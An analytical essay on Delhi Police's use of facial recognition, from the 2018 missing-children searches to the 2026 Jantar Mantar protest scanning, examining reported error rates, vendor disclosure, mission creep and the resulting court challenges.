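The most quoted figure about facial recognition in India is the 2% accuracy reported for Delhi Police's software. It comes from an August 2018 hearing about women who had gone missing from an illegal placement agency. According to NDTV's *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018), the judges suggested using the software to trace the women, and the police's lawyer, Rahul Mehra, replied that it was "not good" and that "there is only two per cent match". He does not seem to have explained how the police calculated this.

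DFRLab's *The global AI industry is intensifying mass surveillance in India* (2020) reports that the "accuracy rate" then fell to 1% in 2019. Jain and Parsheera also describe the 2% as an accuracy rate. Mehra's words better fit the reading that police found a match for about two in every hundred missing people they searched for. That would be a success rate, which depends heavily on whose photographs are in the database. If only two of a hundred missing children live in a children's home whose records the police can search, even perfect software will find only two. The figure is good evidence that the system was not much use for tracing people, but it cannot show how often the software identifies the wrong person.

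Other reports about the same work are hard to reconcile. Hudson's *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days* reports that the software recognised 2,930 children as missing in the April 2018 search of Delhi's children's homes. But Business Standard's *Unacceptable that facial recognition software was not helpful in missing kids cases* (2019) reports that in January 2019 the Delhi High Court called it "unacceptable" that the software had not helped to solve any missing-child case. The 2,930 may have been possible matches that police had yet to confirm, or children missing from other parts of India. The later hearing makes Parsheera's praise for that search look too generous. The audit cites a better sign of false matches, a government admission that the software often matched missing boys with pictures of girls.

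Delhi Police treats a similarity score above 80% as a positive match, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*. The score measures how alike two templates are on the vendor's own scale. A score of 80% doesn't mean the match has an 80% chance of being right, because that chance also depends on the size of the database and on who is in the crowd.

More direct evidence of errors came in 2026. Police told the Supreme Court that their system had spotted 2,873 people with criminal records at a July protest at Jantar Mantar, in central Delhi. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports that at least 25 of them were in jail at the time. The newspaper that found the errors had checked only 205 names, according to *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, an account by the exam-preparation site Civilsdaily. At least 12%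 of the names checked were therefore wrong, which is more worrying than 25 errors out of 2,873 would be.

The 12% does not apply to the whole list, because the 205 were accused of murder, rape and other grave crimes and so were more likely than the rest to be in jail. But a person who was at home that day would also be a false match, and that error cannot be found by checking jail records. The software may have confused two faces, or the police may have stored a photograph under the wrong name, a mistake that a better algorithm would not correct.

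### Why vendors should disclose error rates

Parsheera wants developers and vendors to disclose their training data, their false positive and false negative rates, and information about the underlying models. Data protection law does not require this, because it regulates those who use facial recognition on people, such as a police force, and not companies that only develop or sell the software.

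Without disclosure, an outside tester can find a bias but not its cause. Jain told Scroll.in that he could not determine whether the errors in the audit came from the model or the data, because the companies do not give researchers access to the model. None of the companies answered Scroll.in's requests for comment.

The error rate at the threshold police use would be the most valuable thing to publish. Training data can help explain a bias, but a company could reasonably object to releasing trade secrets or other people's photographs. Even an honest error rate from a vendor would come from the vendor's own test pictures, so police would also need to publish how many faces they scanned, how many alerts they got and how many proved correct. The London trial shows that police can collect most of this.

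The government could demand disclosure in its contracts without waiting for Parliament. But Divij Joshi, a lawyer who has tracked almost 25 Indian facial recognition projects, told Scroll.in that the officials who buy these systems often know very little about how they work. A law requiring disclosure would not depend on these officials knowing what to ask for.

The Florida drugs case shows why a defendant needs access too. The accused never saw the rest of the software's list or the basis for being ranked first. When Parsheera wrote about the case, civil society groups were contesting it before the Florida Supreme Court. First place on the list means only that no other stored face scored higher. If the second face scored almost as high, the defence could ask whether police had investigated that person. If every score was low, the real seller might not have been in the database. The defence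 cannot raise either point properly without the list. Because the software picks out people who look like the culprit, a witness's later recognition of the photograph is weaker evidence than a jury might think.

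## What has Delhi Police's use at protests shown about these concerns?

Delhi Police has used facial recognition on political crowds since at least December 2019, and its record is the best available test of Parsheera's fears for protest.

### Parsheera's protest example

Parsheera gives a hypothetical example in which the authorities ban gatherings in an area under Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973. Anyone who then joins a protest there, however peaceful, breaks the order. Police would then have a breach of the law to investigate, so they could claim the PDP Bill's exemption for investigations. Section 91 of the code already let them demand any "document or other thing" for an investigation. They could therefore compare pictures of the protesters with CCTV footage, student IDs, driving licences and passport records.

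Both powers remain in the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), which replaced the old code in July 2024. Section 163 now covers orders prohibiting assembly, and Section 94 covers demands for documents. The DPDP Act repeats the exemption for investigations.

The demand for records is the weakest step in the example. A power to obtain documents for one investigation doesn't obviously cover a university's whole collection of student photographs, and a judge might well refuse to read it that way. But somebody would first have to find out about the demand and challenge it in court.

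Parsheera also argues that widespread facial recognition can discourage people from moving freely, assembling and speaking, because they fear being identified. Parsheera wrote all this in January 2020, and the comparison with later events below is not Parsheera's.

### From missing children to political crowds

Delhi Police's facial recognition system began with the search for missing children that the Delhi High Court ordered in April 2018, a cause few people would oppose.

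Twenty months later the police were using the software on adults at a political event. Eastern Eye's *Use of facial recognition in Delhi rally sparks privacy fears* reports that a police spokesman confirmed the system, installed to find missing children, had screened the crowd at a rally by Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 22 December 2019. Technology analysts called this a first for India. Protests against a new citizenship law were under way across the country, and The Indian Express reported that some of the faces police were looking for came from footage of earlier protests in Delhi. If so, attending a protest was enough to put some people on a watchlist. The rally took place twelve days before Parsheera's post appeared, so the post's example was less speculative than it may look.

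Riots in north-east Delhi killed 53 people in late February 2020. On 11 March the home minister, Amit Shah, told the lower house of Parliament that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 people involved, and that police had loaded voter ID and driving licence pictures into the software. The next day he told the upper house that the number was 1,922. In February 2021 the police commissioner, S.N. Shrivastava, said that of 1,818 people arrested, police had found 137 by matching faces with criminal records and 94 with the help of driving licence photographs. Those 231 arrests amount to about one for every eight of the 1,922 people Shah had described as identified. Some of the other matches may have been wrong, or police may have lacked further evidence against those people.

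Parsheera listed driving licences as a likely source, and police were searching them within about ten weeks of the post. But in the riots, unlike in the example, police were looking for people suspected of killing, arson and assault. A wide search is much easier to justify for a murder caught on video than for a peaceful breach of an order against assembly.

The government and Delhi Police have described the scope of the police's 9 June 2022 order on facial recognition differently. According to The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*, the home ministry told an MP that the system would track "suspected individuals or known criminals" in accordance with the order. In July 2022, however, the police said in reply to an information request that they generally restricted searches to missing persons, heinous crimes and dead bodies. A.A. Rahim,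 an opposition member of the upper house, includes that reply as evidence in his case against the police, *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026). The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) omits heinous crimes from its summary of this part of the petition, which makes the later expansion look larger than it was.

The ministry's description is much broader than the other. A "known criminal" could be anyone with an old theft conviction, and a "suspected individual" could be almost anyone. Neither description mentions protests.

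This history supports Parsheera's worry about mission creep, though it concerns Delhi's system and not NAFRS. Police took a tool that a court had ordered for finding missing children and used it at a rally, with no reported approval from the court or Parliament. The case is a little less clear after June 2022. The police then had an order they had written themselves, though that is a poor substitute for approval from outside the force, and the equipment they used in 2026 may not run the 2018 software.

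### What police used at Jantar Mantar

A sit-in and hunger strike over the leak of the national medical entrance exam began at Jantar Mantar around 20 June 2026, with police permission. A group called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led it with several student and youth organisations, and the crowd reportedly exceeded 10,000 at its peak. On 20 July a march towards Parliament ended in clashes with the police.

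Rahim alleges that police used:

- a vehicle called Ikshana, supplied by the camera company CP Plus, that analysed live video
- AjnaLens smart glasses, made by Dimension NXG, with facial recognition
- four facial recognition units at the main entrances and exits, linked to the police database
- drones, body-worn cameras and officers' own phones

The evidence for these items varies. The police themselves told the press about the four units. For the glasses, Rahim relies on purchase records, which can show that the police own them but not that officers wore them at the protest. Rahim also alleges that officers took protesters' fingerprints without arresting them and checked the prints through Abhigyan, an NCRB mobile app.

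By 24 July police were claiming to have identified about 2,500 people with criminal records. In an affidavit filed in the Supreme Court in August, they put the figure at 2,873 for the week from 20 to 26 July. According to Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest*, police matched 2,402 people through a database called Crime Kundli and 471 through their dossiers. They linked 92 of the 2,873 to more than ten cases each and classed 47 as "history-sheeters", people whom police keep under watch as habitual offenders.

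A match does not show that the person committed an offence at the protest, or that a court has ever convicted them of anything. The person may not have been there, since at least 25 of those listed were in jail at the time. The police have said that officers check matches in the field before acting on them. If so, they seem to have given the court a count of matches before finishing the checks.

### The police case

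Police had a legitimate reason to watch the site. They reported injuries to officers and damage to property, and a person wanted for murder can still be dangerous at a demonstration. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, also argued that the surveillance was ordinary. According to ANI's *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (2026), he told the Delhi High Court on 24 July that police film every protest under standing orders that follow earlier Supreme Court directions. He said that organisers agree to those orders, that protesters post videos of themselves, and that footage helps police find those responsible if something goes wrong. He called a claim of privacy in a public place "ironical".

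This is a good defence of filming. If police film 10,000 people and later investigate a stone-thrower, they need to identify one person, but live facial recognition checks everyone's identity before anyone has thrown a stone. Rahim alleges that the standing orders do not cover biometric data at all. Mehta's point about public places is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, in which the court said that people do not give up their privacy merely by being in public.

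In August the police argued more narrowly that the system affects only people with criminal records. Live Law's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026) reports that Mehta told the Supreme Court the system "only captures hardened criminals". Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* (2026) adds that a special team would investigate those of the 2,873 with records of serious offences, such as murder or rape, and that protesters without such records would face no investigation.

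"Hardened criminals" is an exaggeration. The 92 people with more than ten cases are about 3% of the total, and the databases include people who have been accused but not convicted. The police also said that the records cover only serious offences. If so, the promise to investigate only matched people with serious records would exclude nobody.

Police in the London trial mostly looked for wanted people, whom they could arrest on the spot. A criminal record is not grounds for arrest, and people with records have the same right to protest as anyone else. Delhi Police would have a stronger case for using a short list of people they were trying to arrest.

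### What happens to everyone else's face?

Menaka Guruswamy, counsel for Rahim, replied to Mehta that police "collect all pictures". This is closer to how the software works. It has to check every passer-by's face against the database to find those with criminal records, so it runs the same search on a student with no record as on a murder suspect, though the results differ.

The police made a more careful claim in the affidavit itself. Roy quotes it in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* as saying that the system does not "automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual present". The claim about maintaining profiles could be true. Software can discard a template within a second if it finds no match, and that would intrude much less than storing every face. The denial that the system captures profiles is harder to defend, unless by "capture" the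 police mean something narrower than photographing a face.

Even if police discard every unmatched template, they may still have the video. They could run it through the software again next year, against a larger database or to look for a particular student, and learn who attended the protest. The most important factors are therefore how long police keep the footage and who may search it. Rahim cites an Indian Express report in which a senior officer said that police were following no retention guidelines and that footage could stay on their systems indefinitely. If that is accurate, a promise not to keep profiles gives protesters little protection.

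Parsheera asked whether police would keep and reuse the data on the unmatched children from the 2018 search. The same question applies to the unmatched protesters. The partial answer available for them is worrying, though there is still no public evidence that police have reused the 2026 footage to identify peaceful protesters.

The involvement of private companies raises the same problem. Guruswamy told the Supreme Court that private companies host data on protesters. But the petition describes only a "real risk" that CP Plus has access to the data, because nobody has disclosed an agreement on how the company must handle it. Publishing the contract would probably resolve most of this uncertainty.

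### Did Parsheera's example come true?

Police accused protesters of defying orders against assembly, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2026), and used facial recognition on a largely peaceful crowd. The Supreme Court evidently considers such orders a problem too. The Leaflet's *Supreme Court Constitutes High-Powered Committee to Probe Police Action* reports that the court set up a committee to examine the protests, including the use of blanket orders under Section 163 as a "routine or pre-emptive measure".

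But nothing published so far connects the two, so the full sequence in Parsheera's example remains unproven. The police justified the face searches by citing the presence of people with criminal records, not the breach of an order. They have described matching faces against their own records in 2026, but have not mentioned student IDs, licences or passports, and no report shows them using Section 94 to collect photographs. They searched driving licences after the 2020 riots, so they can do it, but that was a different kind of case.

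In Parsheera's example, police need an order, a breach and an exemption before they can scan a crowd. Delhi Police scanned a crowd at Jantar Mantar without publicly relying on any of these, so the process was simpler than Parsheera expected.

### Did surveillance keep people away?

Rahim calls the chilling effect "actual and manifest". The petition describes officers pushing cameras into protesters' faces, filming women in rain-soaked clothes, and threatening to send young people's pictures to their parents and colleges. If true, this is intimidation, and a court should treat it as such. But an officer can do all of this with an ordinary phone, so it is weak evidence about facial recognition.

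The size of the crowd doesn't show whether the cameras kept people away. More than 10,000 people came, but that count leaves out those who stayed at home. If numbers fell after 24 July, when newspapers reported the cameras, the cause would also be unclear, because police had used force on the crowd four days earlier. The risk of being beaten probably deters people more than cameras do. Someone would have to ask students who stayed away why they did.

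Parsheera's claim about chilling is plausible, and the events of 2026 are consistent with it but do not prove it. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard that only two protesters had filed complaints with its committee and only one had given a statement, despite notices in more than 149 newspapers, as Roy reports in *CJP Protests*. Counsel had warned at an earlier hearing that witnesses were afraid of exposure, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC brings Jantar Mantar HPEC under its direct supervision*. But the fear counsel described was that names would leak as papers passed between lawyers and officials, and they also spoke of threats against a 14-year-old girl's family. Some protesters may also distrust the committee.

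### The court cases

The first challenge came before the violence of 20 July. *PIL Before Delhi High Court Alleges Continued Police Surveillance Of Peaceful Protesters* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported on 15 July that Aishe Ghosh, a leader of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), had filed a petition accusing the police of violating protesters' rights to privacy, dignity, free speech and assembly. Her lawyer, Nandita Rao, accepted that the state may record protests for legitimate purposes but asked for rules on how it collects, stores and uses the recordings, pointing out that even telephone tapping has a protocol. On 28 July the judges suggested that Ghosh study the police procedures and the data protection Act and then file a fresh petition (Prasad, 2026, *Jantar Mantar Protests*).

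Rahim's petition reached the Supreme Court the same day. Rahim asks the Court to stop police from using facial recognition on peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law authorising it. Failing that, Rahim wants a data protection impact assessment before every deployment. This second request resembles Parsheera's proposed case-by-case framework, but it would achieve little if the police assessed themselves and nobody could reject the result. The Pioneer reports that, according to the petition, police confirmed in a reply to an information request that they made no such assessment. The petition's main text states only that nothing suggests they made one.

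Rahim also wants people who were at the protest to be able to find out whether police hold their images or match results, and to have them deleted. This would directly address the problem for people whose images produced no match, as long as making a request did not give police a name to attach to a face.

The Supreme Court agreed on 13 August to hear the petition, and on 20 August it set up a five-member committee under a retired judge, R. Subhash Reddy. ThePrint's *SC ex-judge to head 5-member panel probing ‘police excesses’* (2026) reports that the committee must examine whether facial recognition surveillance is compatible with privacy and freedom of assembly, while the Court keeps the wider constitutional questions for itself. The Court also told police to preserve their CCTV, drone and body-camera footage and give the committee the full record. That is sensible because the footage may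 show police violence, but it also keeps pictures of thousands of peaceful people on file for now.

Progress since then has been slow. The committee's complaints portal opened only on 14 October. In early November the committee told the Court that a lack of complaints and supporting material had hindered its work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jantar Mantar Protests* (2026). The Court asked for reports within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Jantar Mantar July protests* (2026), and listed the case for 2 December.

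The shortage of witnesses should matter less for facial recognition than for the allegations of violence. A student can describe a beating, but probably doesn't know whether a camera matched their face or how long police will keep the video. The committee could learn more from the system's logs, its deletion settings and the suppliers' contracts, which it can request without a complaint from a protester. The Supreme Court had not ruled on whether the scanning was legal when it ordered the inquiry, and its order does not stop police from scanning future protests.
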